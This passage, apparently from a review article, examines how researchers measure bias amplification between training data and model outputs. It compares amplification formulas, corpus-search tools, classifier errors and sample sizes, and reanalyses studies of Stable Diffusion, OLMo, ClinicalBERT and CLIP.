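In another control, Proskurina and colleagues used each new model to write biographies but restarted training from the same earlier model every time, so changes to the parameters couldn't accumulate. The gap still rose, to 17.9 after five rounds. They conclude that the generated text is the main cause and that repeatedly updating one model strengthens the effect.

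The second part of that conclusion doesn't hold for their other generation method, in which the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three human-written examples. With a restart in each round, the gap reached 18.9 and stereotype preference reached 61.6%. Without restarts, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then fell to 13.5. By then the model's MMLU score was 24.6%, about chance on a four-option test, and its accuracy at recognising professions had dropped from 80% to 72%. The gap may have narrowed only because the model had become worse at the task.

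## How amplification is measured and how the measures mislead

Hall and colleagues measured amplification by comparing shares in a model's labels with shares in the true labels. Researchers use several formulas for this comparison, and the same two percentages can count as amplification under one and as a reduction in bias under another.

### Five formulas

The original measure comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*. They studied models that label photographs with an activity or object and with the gender of the person shown. Their bias score for an activity is a group's share of the images showing it:

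b = images of the activity with this group / images of the activity with any group

amplification = b in the model's labels − b in the training data

"Men Also Like Shopping" counts a group only if its share of an activity's training images is above 1 divided by the number of groups, which for men and women means above 50%, and then averages over activities. Women appeared in 66% of the training images of cooking and in 84% of the images that the model labelled as cooking, so the amplification is 18 points. The abstract reports this result as a disparity growing from over 33% to 68%, because it subtracts the men's share from the women's. The average amplification over all activities was 5 points, although only 45.75% of activities showed any.

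Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. They measured how far the share of women is from an even split:

distance from even = |output − 50| − |data − 50|

With two groups, this gives the same number as Zhao's score unless the majority changes from one group to the other. Seshadri and colleagues left out occupations where that happened.

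The simplest formula is the signed difference, which is the group's share in the output minus its share in the data.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, first check whether the group and the trait occur together more often than chance would predict, given how common each is:

the link is positive if P(group and trait) > P(group) × P(trait)

If a gender and an activity are positively linked in the data, amplification is the output share minus the data share. If they are negatively linked, it is the data share minus the output share, so making a rare combination rarer also counts as amplification. The measure calculates the effect of a person's gender on the predicted activity separately from the effect of the activity on the predicted gender.

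Finally, the odds ratio compares the odds of a trait in the output with its odds in the data:

odds ratio = [output / (1 − output)] / [data / (1 − data)]

An odds ratio of 1 means no change. The odds ratio gives the same strength of change whichever outcome we count, unlike a ratio of percentages. For example, if women's odds fall to a third of what they were, men's odds triple.

The table applies all five measures to the same hypothetical cases. Women make up 40% of people in the image data. Smuggling appears in 2% of descriptions of people in general, and fraud in 0.5%. Zhao and colleagues designed their score for cases like the first two. For the text cases, the table uses whichever outcome is more common in the data, mentioning the trait or not mentioning it.

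| Share measured | Data | Output | Zhao's score | Distance from even | Signed difference | Directional | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women among engineers | 25% | 10% | +15 | +15 | −15 | +15 | 0.33 |
| Women among librarians | 45% | 55% | −10 | 0 | +10 | +10 | 1.49 |
| Smuggling, small people | 60% | 80% | +20 | +20 | +20 | +20 | 2.67 |
| Fraud, large nationality | 1% | 3% | −2 | −2 | +2 | +2 | 3.06 |

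The formulas agree only about smuggling, where the association is already above 50% and gets stronger. For the engineers, the signed difference is negative because it tracks women's share, which has fallen. A reader who took a negative number to mean "less bias" would miss that the bias has grown.

The fraud case matters most for rare associations. The model links the nationality with fraud three times as often as its data do, 3% of the time instead of 1%, yet measured bias falls by 2 points because 3% is closer to an even split. An even split is a sensible reference for men and women, but not for how often descriptions of a nationality should mention fraud. This measure records a fall in bias whenever an association starts below 50% and grows without passing it.

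Zhao's score has a related problem with small groups. Suppose a dataset labels ten ethnic groups, and one group makes up 1% of the people but 4% of the street sellers. If a model raises the 4% to 8%, the score doesn't count the change, because 4% is below the 10% cut-off. The directional measure would count it, because 4% is above the group's overall share.

The odds ratio detects changes in rare associations, but it can make a negligible change look large. A rise from 0.01% to 0.03% gives an odds ratio of about 3, although it affects only two more answers in ten thousand. Publishing both shares is therefore safest, because a reader can use them to calculate the signed difference, the distance from even and the odds ratio. For the directional measure, the reader also needs the overall rate in the data, such as women's share of all the people pictured.

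### One model, several verdicts

These disagreements also occur with real models. Wang and Russakovsky reanalysed the predictions that Zhao and colleagues released for COCO, a set of everyday photographs. Men appeared in 56% of the images with ovens, so ovens count as linked to men under Zhao's score. But men made up about 71% of the people in the dataset, so ovens appeared with women more often than chance would predict. In the model's predictions, the men's share of oven images was another 10 points lower. The model had strengthened the link between women and ovens, but its score on Zhao's measure was −0.10, which indicates a reduction in bias.

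The images with keyboards show why it can help to separate the two directions. The men's share rose from 70% in the data to 83% in the model's labels because the model labelled too many of the people beside keyboards as men. It labelled keyboards in men's images less often than it should have (0.20% of them instead of 0.32%), so a developer would need to correct the gender labels, not the object labels.

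Most of the measured amplification came from the rule for turning the model's probabilities into labels, much as decoding can exaggerate an association in text. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the probability at which it chose "man" so that the two rates matched, average amplification on Zhao's score fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The correction method that Zhao and colleagues had proposed reduced it only to 0.021.

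The choice of baseline can even reverse the result. Wang and Russakovsky had a version of BERT fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations, then compared the same output with several baselines. Amplification was 0.137 against an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 against counts from Wikipedia (part of BERT's training data) and −0.125 against US labour statistics.

*DPA* (Tokas, Nair and Kerner, 2024) compared five measures of amplification on nine image classifiers trained on the same photographs of activities. SqueezeNet had the least amplification of the nine on the directional measure but the most on Zhao's score. With a subset that had equal numbers of men and women for every activity, both measures gave zero for all nine models, because both assume that balanced data contain no bias to amplify.

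That assumption fails when the pictures contain clues that nobody has labelled. In a similar test on COCO, the team balanced the labelled objects by gender and then gradually masked the people. The model increasingly relied on other objects, such as unlabelled skis and ski poles, to guess the person's gender. The new measure that Tokas and colleagues propose, DPA, can detect this. It uses a separate model to test how well gender predicts the activity, or the reverse, and calls this predictability the bias:

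DPA = (bias in model − bias in data) / (bias in model + bias in data)

DPA is 1 when bias rises from 0 to 0.05, but only 0.03 when bias rises from 0.90 to 0.95. It is a poor choice for studying stereotypes about a small ethnic group because it combines all groups and activities, so opposite changes can cancel out and there is no separate result for a particular group and trait.

DPA also defines unbiased data differently from the directional measure. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the employer hires 50 of the men and 25 of the women. The directional measure classifies these data as unbiased because a quarter of each group got the job. DPA classifies them as biased because the four combinations of gender and outcome have unequal counts. Tokas and colleagues recommend the directional measure for cases like this.

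Measures for generated text can also vary with the software used to interpret the sentences. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) cites a finding that LIC, a measure of amplification in image captions, can give inconsistent results depending on which model converts the captions into numbers. Some papers, including one by Subramonian and colleagues, use "amplification" to mean a ratio of disparities between groups, so readers need to check which quantity a figure describes.

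### Errors in counting the data

All of these formulas use the share in the training data, which researchers usually estimate by searching for words. But two words can appear in the same document without the text connecting them. Suppose that 300 of the 500 documents about the imaginary people contain the word "smuggling", but only 180 link the people with it, while the rest quote a denial or discuss somebody else. The true conditional share is then 36%, not the 60% that the word count gives. A model that mentions smuggling in 50% of its descriptions has amplified the association by 14 points, but the word count would show a 10-point reduction.

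Ambiguous names cause similar errors. "Georgian" can refer to a country, an American state or a style of architecture. When Seshadri and colleagues searched captions for "president", they found heads of companies and a basketball team's president of operations, whereas Stable Diffusion usually drew a national leader. A few false matches hardly affect the figures for a large group, but if a small people's name is also a common surname, most of the matches may be unrelated to them. Researchers can reduce both errors by reading a random sample of matches, and for a group with 500 documents they could read them all. Even an accurate count may not be comparable with the output if captions and prompts describe people differently.

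Traits with a count of zero need a different solution. Suppose none of a group's 40 mentions in the corpus concerns fraud, but 2 of 100 generated descriptions do. The odds in the data are zero, so the odds ratio is infinite. The usual remedy, called smoothing, is to add a small constant to every count. But the result then depends heavily on the constant:

| Constant added to each count | Odds ratio |
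|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 8.6 |

A researcher could find almost no amplification or a great deal, depending on the constant they choose. With counts this small, reporting the raw numbers is more sensible than reporting a ratio.

For most commercial models, nobody outside the company can count what is in the training data. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, noted that the developers of GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of their training data. Researchers can compare such a model with an open corpus instead, but any difference they find could come from the model or from differences between the open corpus and the model's actual training data.

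Even when a corpus is open, the available version may differ from the one a model was trained on. Elazar and colleagues examined ten corpora, and only three were exactly the versions used to train a listed model: C4, its larger relative mC4-en, and the Pile, on which Pythia was trained. For the models linked to six of the others, including Stable Diffusion, the training data differed in some way or was private. About half of the documents in two of the ten corpora were duplicates. If the developer removed duplicates before training and the researcher didn't, a much-copied news story would count for far more in the analysis than it did in training.

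### Search tools for open corpora

WIMBD, a tool built by Elazar and colleagues, can count and search text in all ten corpora, which total more than 35 terabytes. For example, a researcher can count the documents that contain both "nurse" and "she". Two words at opposite ends of a long document count as appearing together, even if the document was split for training and the words ended up in different pieces. This seems to matter little in practice. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) compared WIMBD's counts with counts from the pieces of text that a model received in training, and found a correlation of 0.99, though WIMBD's counts were slightly too high.

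Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) introduced Infini-gram, which counts exact phrases of any length. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All the places where "known for smuggling" begins are therefore next to each other in the list. The software finds the first and last of these, and the distance between them gives the count. This takes about 20 milliseconds in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. The public version now covers the full training data of several OLMo models, about 4.6 trillion tokens each.

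Infini-gram can also estimate which word comes next after a given phrase. If the phrase never appears in the corpus, the software drops words from the beginning until it finds a match. This can be misleading for rare groups. In a phrase such as "the [name of a people] are known for", the name is near the beginning, so the software may drop it. The estimate would then be based on what follows "are known for" regardless of the subject, and a researcher who didn't check the length of the matched phrase could mistake it for evidence of what the corpus contains about the group.

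*API Endpoint*, the documentation for infini-gram's public version, describes other limits on searches for two terms together. By default, the terms must be within 100 tokens of each other. If one of them has more than 50,000 matches, the software checks a random 50,000 of the documents that contain it and estimates the total. The estimate can be zero even for simple pairs such as "birds" and "oil".

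Rare groups are especially likely to disappear in this way. Suppose "smuggling" appears in two million documents, 20 of which also name a certain people. The sample would cover 2.5% of the documents and have a 60% chance of including none of the 20. It would be better to retrieve every document that names the people and look for "smuggling" in those.

The search also matches tokens rather than characters, so it can miss a word that is tokenized differently in the corpus than in the query. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a later version that avoids this problem by searching the raw text.

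OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model's answer and works back to its training data. It finds the longest passages in the answer that also appear word for word in the training data. It keeps a small number of them, favouring long passages and unusual words, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. The process takes about 4.5 seconds and covers post-training data as well as the pretraining corpus.

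OLMoTrace is useful for finding a possible source, but it can't measure a conditional share, because the ten documents it returns are not a count of all the matches. A short stereotype made of common words would probably not be among the passages it keeps, and it also misses paraphrases. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. The tool did well on very short passages but much worse than a rival method on passages of more than 15 tokens, because each new name broke the match. Liu and colleagues, who developed OLMoTrace, warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an answer.

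### Errors in reading the output

To measure amplification in a model's outputs, researchers usually need a classifier to decide which group each generated person belongs to. Even 95% accuracy is far too low for a small group. Suppose 20 of 1,000 generated images show members of a group, and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time for members and non-members alike. On average, it will correctly label 19 members and mislabel 49 non-members as members, so the group's measured share will be 6.8% instead of 2%.

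| | Actual number | Labelled as members |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the group | 20 | 19 |
| Everyone else | 980 | 49 |
| Total | 1,000 | 68 |

The measured share is 6.8%, more than three times the true share, and 49 of the 68 people labelled as members are not members. The errors also make real changes look proportionally smaller. If the true share triples from 1% to 3%, the measured share rises only from 5.9% to 7.7%.

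Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates:

true share = (measured share − false positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate − false negative rate)

With the figures above, this gives (6.8% − 5%) / 0.9, or 2%. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate. If that rate is really 6%, the same measurement implies a true share of 0.9%.

Using the same classifier on the training images and the generated ones can still give a misleading comparison, because its accuracy may differ between them. Suppose a group makes up 2% of both sets, but the classifier's error rate is 5% for blurry web photographs and 3% for sharper generated pictures. The group's measured share would fall from 6.8% to 4.9%, although the model had reproduced its true share exactly.

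Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP to classify gender and cite an accuracy above 95% across racial categories on a standard test of faces. That accuracy is adequate for their comparison of women and men, where the shares are mostly large. But a classifier with only two categories can't measure non-binary people, as they acknowledge. They also inferred gender from first names, using a tool that they say probably works less well for non-Western names.

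Measured shares also depend on which images are counted. Seshadri and colleagues kept only images with a single face for which CLIP gave one gender a probability of at least 90%. This removes unclear cases, but it can change the shares if the filter rejects one group more often. In the example of 1,000 images above, if a filter discarded 40% of the small group's images and 10% of the rest, 12 of the group's images would remain among 894, and its share would fall from 2% to 1.3%.

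Refusals have the same effect in text. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 1,000 times what our imaginary people are known for. It refuses 500 times, mentions smuggling 300 times and mentions something else 200 times. Smuggling then appears in 30% of all responses but 60% of actual answers. The 60% matches the strength of the association in the corpus, and the 30% is how often a user would see it. Both are important to report. Answers can also depend on whether the question is open or multiple-choice, which is another reason to publish the exact prompts.

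### How many samples are enough?

Small shares need large samples. For a test at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), the number of samples needed in each condition is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares.

| Difference to detect | Samples per condition |
|---|---|
| 25% against 10% | About 100 |
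| 1% against 3% | About 770 |
| 1% against 2% | About 2,300 |
| 1% against 2%, with 5% classifier error | About 11,500 |

Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 images for each combination of prompt and occupation, which is more than enough to detect a fall from 25% to 10% but too few to reliably detect a doubling from 1% to 2%. If researchers can count every relevant document in the corpus, the share measured in the data has no sampling error, and about 1,000 outputs are enough to tell 2% from 1%.

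These figures assume that every output concerns the group. If only 2% of a model's answers to a general prompt mention the group, a researcher would need about 115,000 answers to obtain 2,300 that do. Naming the group in the prompt requires far fewer answers, but it measures only how the model describes the group when prompted, not how often the group appears in answers to general prompts.

More samples from a single model can't show how much the result would vary if the developer retrained it. Wang and Russakovsky found that 25 of 48 recent papers on fairness reported results without error bars. Testing many groups also produces false alarms, since about one comparison in twenty will pass a 5% test by chance when there is no real difference.

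### Attributes nobody listed

So far, the researcher has had to decide in advance which groups and traits to count. Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAIGen*, try to find rare attributes in image generators without a list. They generate 5,000 images from one prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", and record the model's internal activity for each. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity down into separate features, then shows which features are active in which images. Each feature gets a score:

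minority score = distinctiveness × (1 − frequency)

Frequency is the fraction of images in which the feature is active. Distinctiveness is how much the images that activate it differ from the average image, as measured by CLIP. Without distinctiveness, the method would pick up many rare features that are just noise. Finally, a language model takes the images that activate a high-scoring feature most strongly and describes what they have in common.

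The rare attributes the method found for doctors included being a woman, which most auditors would have expected, and appearing in a framed portrait. For "a photo of an assistant", it found cats and dogs. Rare attributes are not always socially important, so a person still has to decide which ones matter. They are also not extremely rare. They appeared in about 20% of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images on average, compared with about 94% for the attributes found by OpenBias, an earlier method that looks for what a model produces too often. In a study, 25 participants saw the rare attributes in 7% of images of chief executives and 26% of images of sheriffs.

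Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha and colleagues also tested what happens when a user suppresses the majority group. SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, drew White people in 95.6% of its pictures of doctors and 87.0% of its pictures of managers. The team then told the model to avoid features such as "caucasian" and "european", and generated 500 new images for each occupation. The share of White people fell substantially, while the share of Black people rose sharply and the share of East Asian people rose only modestly. An audit that tracked only the White share would have shown a large improvement, but not that Black people had gained far more than East Asian people. The experiment covers two occupations and one crude instruction, so other methods of suppression might divide the gains differently.

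RAIGen can find only attributes that the model already represents. If a model has never learned to draw members of a small people, no feature will correspond to them, and RAIGen will miss the omission. When the team adapted OpenBias to suggest groups that people might expect to see, such as non-binary cashiers, the suggested attributes were almost absent from the images, so the two approaches find different gaps. RAIGen also defines rarity by the model's own output, so checking whether the model has made an attribute rarer still requires counting it in the training images.

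### What a claim of amplification should report

- The group's share in the data and in the output, with the counts behind each and the overall rate in the data, as well as any summary score.
- The formula, and what it treats as unbiased.
- The exact corpus and search terms, whether the model was trained on that version, and how many matches really assert the link when a person reads them.
- The prompts, how closely they resemble the training text, and the decoding settings.
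- The number of refusals and discarded outputs for each group.
- The classifier's error rates for the group in question, measured separately on training data and generated output.
- A confidence interval for the difference, the number of training runs, and the number of groups and traits tested.

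## Comparisons of training data with model output

Few teams have measured the same association in both a large model's training data and its output. In the best-known attempt, amplification looked strong at first but turned out to be very small.

### Stable Diffusion and its captions

Seshadri and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion with its training set, LAION, for 62 occupations. For each occupation, they randomly sampled 500 training images whose captions named it. They generated pictures with four prompts, which asked for a photo of the person's face, a portrait photo, a photo of the person smiling and a photo of the person at work. On average, the generated pictures were 12.57 points further from an even split between women and men than the training images were. For example, women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but 10% of those in the generated pictures.

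However, none of the prompts named a gender, whereas 59.5% of the training captions did. Captions named a person's gender more often when it was unusual for the job, which is a form of reporting bias. Among training images of mechanics, 68% of the women had captions that named their gender, compared with 30% of the men.

To see why this matters, suppose that women appear in 200 of 1,000 training images of mechanics.

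| Captions | Women | Men | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Those that name a gender | 136 | 240 | 36% |
| Those that do not | 64 | 560 | 10% |

The prompt "a photo of a mechanic" resembles the captions in the last row, so a model that had learned these images perfectly would draw women in 10% of its pictures. Comparing that figure with the 20% in the first row would suggest that the model had halved women's share. The real figures for engineers follow this pattern closely. Women appeared in 40% of the images whose captions named a gender, 10% of the other images, and 10% of the generated pictures.

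Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with training captions that were more like their prompts. In one version, they left out captions with gender words. In another, they used software that represents the meaning of a sentence as numbers to choose the 500 captions closest in meaning to each prompt. Choosing captions this way also reduced the mismatch over "president", because the training images now mostly showed world leaders.

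| Training images used | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest captions without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification disappeared, although the generated pictures were the same throughout.

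### The amplification that remains

The remaining 4.35 points vary widely between prompts. The figure was 1.11 for faces, 3.06 for people smiling, 4.05 for people at work and 8.72 for portraits. The first two were not significantly different from zero. Wording can also reverse the direction of a bias. Stable Diffusion generated mostly men for a portrait of an attorney and mostly women for an attorney at work, so an audit that used only one of these prompts could find a bias in either direction, depending on which it chose.

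In a final test, the team used the training captions as prompts and generated ten images from each. The average amplification fell to 0.68 points, partly because some captions, such as "young female mechanic", specify the person's gender. When a caption named a gender, the generated person's gender matched that of the person in the training image 98.4% of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. Both amplification figures were significantly above zero, so the model slightly amplified the bias in its data.

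Seshadri and colleagues call this test a lower bound because people don't normally write prompts identical to training captions. They can't say exactly where the remaining amplification comes from. Some captions without gender words still contain clues, such as "bearded". Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP to interpret prompts, and some of the bias may have come from CLIP's training data, which are private.

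The matched comparison is the right way to test whether training exaggerates associations, and by that test this model exaggerates them slightly. It does not measure what users see, however. Someone who asks for a picture of an engineer will still see a woman only 10% of the time, even though women make up 25% of the engineers in the training images. The cause is how people write captions, so Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to look more like the prompts that people use.

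The same mechanism could affect small groups much more. Suppose 20 of 1,000 training images of mechanics show members of a small ethnic group. Captions name the group in 18 of those images, but give the ethnicity of only 49 of the other 980 mechanics. The images whose captions don't mention ethnicity then show 2 members of the group and 931 other people. Given a prompt that doesn't mention ethnicity, a model that had learned this data perfectly would produce a member of the group about 0.2% of the time, a tenth of their share in the data. These numbers are hypothetical, and Seshadri and colleagues studied only women and men.

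### Occupations in Dolma and OLMo

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, made a similar comparison for text, using OLMo 7B and its pretraining corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they retrieved a sample of 100,000 documents and looked for sentences that contained both the occupation and gendered words such as "he" or "her". Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest share of female words, at 84.8%.

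They then had the base model continue 23 openings for each occupation, such as "The mechanic works" and "On a typical day, the mechanic". They also tested two post-trained versions. OLMo 7B SFT was trained on example answers, and OLMo 7B Instruct was also trained on preferences between answers. They generated 50 responses to each prompt at each of four decoding settings, which produced about three million texts.

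The stereotype score is the average distance between women's share and an even split. A score of 0.25 means that women's share is on average 25 percentage points above or below 50%.

| | Stereotype score | Average change in women's share from the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 0.25 | |
| OLMo 7B (base model) | 0.35 | −8.5 points |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 0.21 | +10.5 points |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 0.25 | +27.1 points |

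The base model was further from an even split than its corpus, mostly because it wrote about women less. OLMo 7B Instruct had the same score as the corpus, but its imbalance was in the other direction. It wrote about women more often than men in most occupations, so post-training did not restore the proportions in the data.

Post-training may not account for the whole change from 0.35 to 0.21 or 0.25, because the prompts also changed. A base model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so the team gave the two tuned models different prompts from the base model, such as "Describe a specific person who is a mechanic." Comparing finished models also can't show when a bias arose. That requires checkpoints from during training, such as the OLMo 2 checkpoints that Yahia and colleagues scored.

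The objection from the image study applies to some extent to the base model's 8.5 points. If writers specify "female mechanic" more often than "male mechanic", such phrases raise women's share in the corpus. But they state the gender before the occupation, so they tell us little about how a model should continue a neutral opening such as "The mechanic works". The problem is probably smaller than with captions, because in ordinary text a pronoun often comes after the occupation, and the model has to predict it. Thaler and colleagues didn't match their openings to sentences from Dolma, so the size of the effect is unknown.

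They counted a model response as male or female only if all its gendered words were of one gender, and discarded responses that mixed the two. They describe this step only for the model's output. If they kept mixed sentences when counting the corpus, the two measures could give different results even for identical texts.

For example, suppose 200 texts about mechanics each use one gendered word for the mechanic, who is a woman in 60 of them. Half of the texts also use one gendered word for a customer, who is equally likely to be a man or a woman. If we count every gendered word, 110 out of 300 are female, or 37%. If we discard the 50 texts that mention both genders, 45 of the remaining 150 mention only women, or 30%. A researcher who used the first method for the corpus and the second for the model's output would find a 7-point fall in women's share even if the two sets of texts were identical.

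Decoding made little difference in this study. The base model's bias exceeded the corpus's under plain sampling, a temperature of 0.7 and two rules that exclude unlikely words, so sharpening can't be the main cause. In a regression, decoding and prompt type explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. But most of that variation presumably comes from differences between occupations, so even a small fraction could matter. If women's share has a standard deviation of 20 points, 3% of the variation corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, which is not negligible beside a change of 8.5 points.

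The base model may well amplify the bias, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the headline figures. Thaler and colleagues didn't run a counterpart to the caption test, which would take real sentences from Dolma, cut each one off just before its first gendered word, and have the model continue it. We therefore can't tell how much of the 8.5 points would remain under that test.

### Diseases in the Pile

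Some studies compare rankings of groups instead of their shares. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for six racial or ethnic groups in the Pile. They then tested Pythia and Mamba models, which differ in design but were both trained only on the Pile. They used ten sentence patterns, such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America", and ranked the groups for each disease by the models' scores.

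In the Pile, White people were the group mentioned most often with 87 of the 89 diseases. The models usually ranked either Black or White people first, and their top-ranked group often differed from the Pile's. The models' rankings were generally closer to the Pile's than to real disease rates, especially for gender, and their correlation with real rates was close to zero.

The low correlation between the models' rankings and real disease rates is weak evidence that the models lack medical knowledge. The real figures are rates per 10,000 people. They were available for only 15 of the diseases, and Indigenous people often had the highest rate. Suppose a disease affects 5% of a group of 200 million people and 10% of a group of 3 million. The smaller group has twice the risk, but the larger one has 10 million patients and the smaller one 300,000. It is therefore true that patients are "usually"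 from the larger group, and a model that ranked that group first would be correct but would disagree with the ranking by rate.

The corpus counts are also flawed because they include phrases such as "white blood cells". The software that could have separated these from references to people was too slow for a corpus of this size.

In *Cross-Care*, Indigenous people ranked second from last in the Pile for 86 of the 89 diseases, but the models ranked Hispanic people second from last for almost every disease. Pacific Islanders came last in both. When a group has nearly the same rank for every disease, its score probably depends more on the group's name than on the disease. A word that seldom follows "patients are usually" would get a low score whatever disease came before it. Chen and colleagues also found that the models' rankings matched the corpus no better for frequently mentioned diseases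 than for rarely mentioned ones.

Comparing rankings can't establish amplification. If two groups account for 51% and 49% of mentions in a corpus, but 90% and 10% in a model's output, their ranking is the same in both.

### When a model contradicts its corpus

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) reports that most of the model's bias does not come from its training data. ClinicalBERT is a version of BERT with further training on hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a database of more than 40,000 patients at one American hospital. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female", and measured the probability the model assigned to words like "agitated", "refused" and "agreed" in each sentence. Soetan compared each result with the result for the same sentence about a White man.

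For each significant difference, Soetan then checked whether the word was also more or less common in the notes of patients from that group. In 21 of 32 cases (65.6%), the model and the notes differed in opposite directions. For Black patients, this happened in 12 of 15 cases (80%). Soetan classifies all these contradictions as bias amplification.

A contradiction is not an amplification in the usual sense, because the model reverses the association in the data instead of strengthening it. For example, "refused" appeared 15.38 times per 10,000 tokens in the notes of Black patients and 7.75 times in those of White patients, but the model gave the word a lower probability for Black women than for White men. The next table shows how the method would label several possible outcomes for a word that is twice as common in one group's notes as in the reference group's.

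| Model's probability, relative to the reference group | Soetan's label | What happened to the association |
|---|---|---|
| Half as high | Amplification | It reversed |
| 1.2 times as high | Reflection | It weakened |
| Twice as high | Reflection | The model inherited it |
| Four times as high | Reflection | The model amplified it |

A model that exaggerated every association in its corpus would therefore have an amplification rate of zero. The reversals may still do harm, though this is a different problem from exaggeration. The tested model gave lower probabilities to "agreed", "requested" and "declined" for Black patients, which could lead it to describe them as less active in decisions about their care.

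The contradictions also depend on very few word occurrences. All the published rates for Asian patients are multiples of about 4.76, as they would be if each word appeared between zero and eight times. The rates for Black patients also fit whole-number counts, with six appearances of "agitated" and seven of "agreed". If each of these two words had appeared one fewer time, its rate would have been lower for Black patients than for White patients. The paper individually lists only 17 of the 32 significant findings. Nine of the 17 are contradictions for Black patients, and four of those involve "agitated" or "agreed" and would have become reflections with the lower counts.

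A mismatch could have other explanations. Soetan sorted the notes by the patient's race in the hospital's records, but the model learned only from the text of the notes, which may not mention race. As Soetan acknowledges, the inserted descriptions may be rare in real notes, and overall word rates ignore context. BERT had also learned from general text before it saw any hospital notes, and some associations could have come from that text. The audit shows that word rates in the notes predict this model's behaviour poorly, but not that the model created the differences.

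### Which datasets go with biased models

Instead of counting anything in the training data, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, compared many models with one another. They tested 131 CLIP models, which had trained on 26 datasets and had between 102 million and 5 billion parameters. CLIP represents each picture or piece of text as a list of numbers, and the similarity of two lists shows how closely the model associates them. The researchers used 26 tests of whether a model associates one group more closely than another with pleasant things:

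d = (average leaning of group X − average leaning of group Y) / standard deviation of all leanings

An item's leaning is its average similarity to pleasant words or pictures minus its average similarity to unpleasant ones. A positive d means the model's associations favour the group that people usually favour, such as young people over old people or European Americans over African Americans.

In a regression on all the results, the training dataset was the only feature that significantly predicted d. The model's design, number of parameters and number of training examples did not. The reference dataset was CC12M, whose makers had replaced people's names with a general word for "person". On average, d was 0.608 higher for models trained on DFN, a dataset that a neural network had filtered for quality, than for those trained on CC12M. This is a large difference, since the standard deviation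 across all the models and tests was about 0.77. Models trained on datasets with simpler quality filters also had a higher d than those trained on CC12M, by 0.36 for DataComp and 0.40 for CommonPool.

Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering for performance tends to make social bias worse. This fits the finding that filters for text corpora remove more from some groups than from others, but their regression can't separate bias from competence well. Eight of the 26 tests don't involve people and instead measure whether a model associates flowers with pleasantness more than insects, or musical instruments more than weapons. Better models scored higher on these tests, with overall correlations of 0.56 and 0.78 between d and performance on other tasks. A dataset that produces better models would therefore get a higher average score even if it had no effect on social bias.

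The results for people were less consistent. Bias in favour of European Americans rose with model performance only when the test used only pictures (a correlation of 0.35). In the gender tests, the expected bias is an association between women and pleasantness, and better models showed less of it in two of the four versions.

The study is fairly good evidence that the choice of data matters more than the design of the model, at least among CLIP models, but it doesn't show why. A filter might strengthen the skew in a dataset, which the model then inherits, or it might leave the skew unchanged but remove noisy captions, so that the model learns the same association more clearly. Distinguishing these explanations would require counting the associations before and after filtering.

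### What a correlation can establish

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M's images. For each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they then calculated women's share of the images whose captions contained the word.

These shares predicted the models' gender bias well. For one CLIP model trained on this dataset, the correlation was between 0.75 and 0.84, depending on the test pictures. For Stable Diffusion, the correlation between women's share in the data and their share in the generated pictures was 0.80. Girrbach and colleagues report that a straight line through the data predicts 60% to 70% of the models' gender bias.

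A correlation can't show that models inherit 60% to 70% of their bias from the training data and add the rest. The next table gives women's share of five imaginary occupations in the training data and in the output of three models.

| Training data | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 30% | 45% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 55% |
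| 70% | 70% | 90% | 60% |

All three models have a correlation of exactly 1 with the data. Model A inherits the bias, model B doubles it and model C halves it. The difference lies in the slope of the line:

share in output = a + b × share in data

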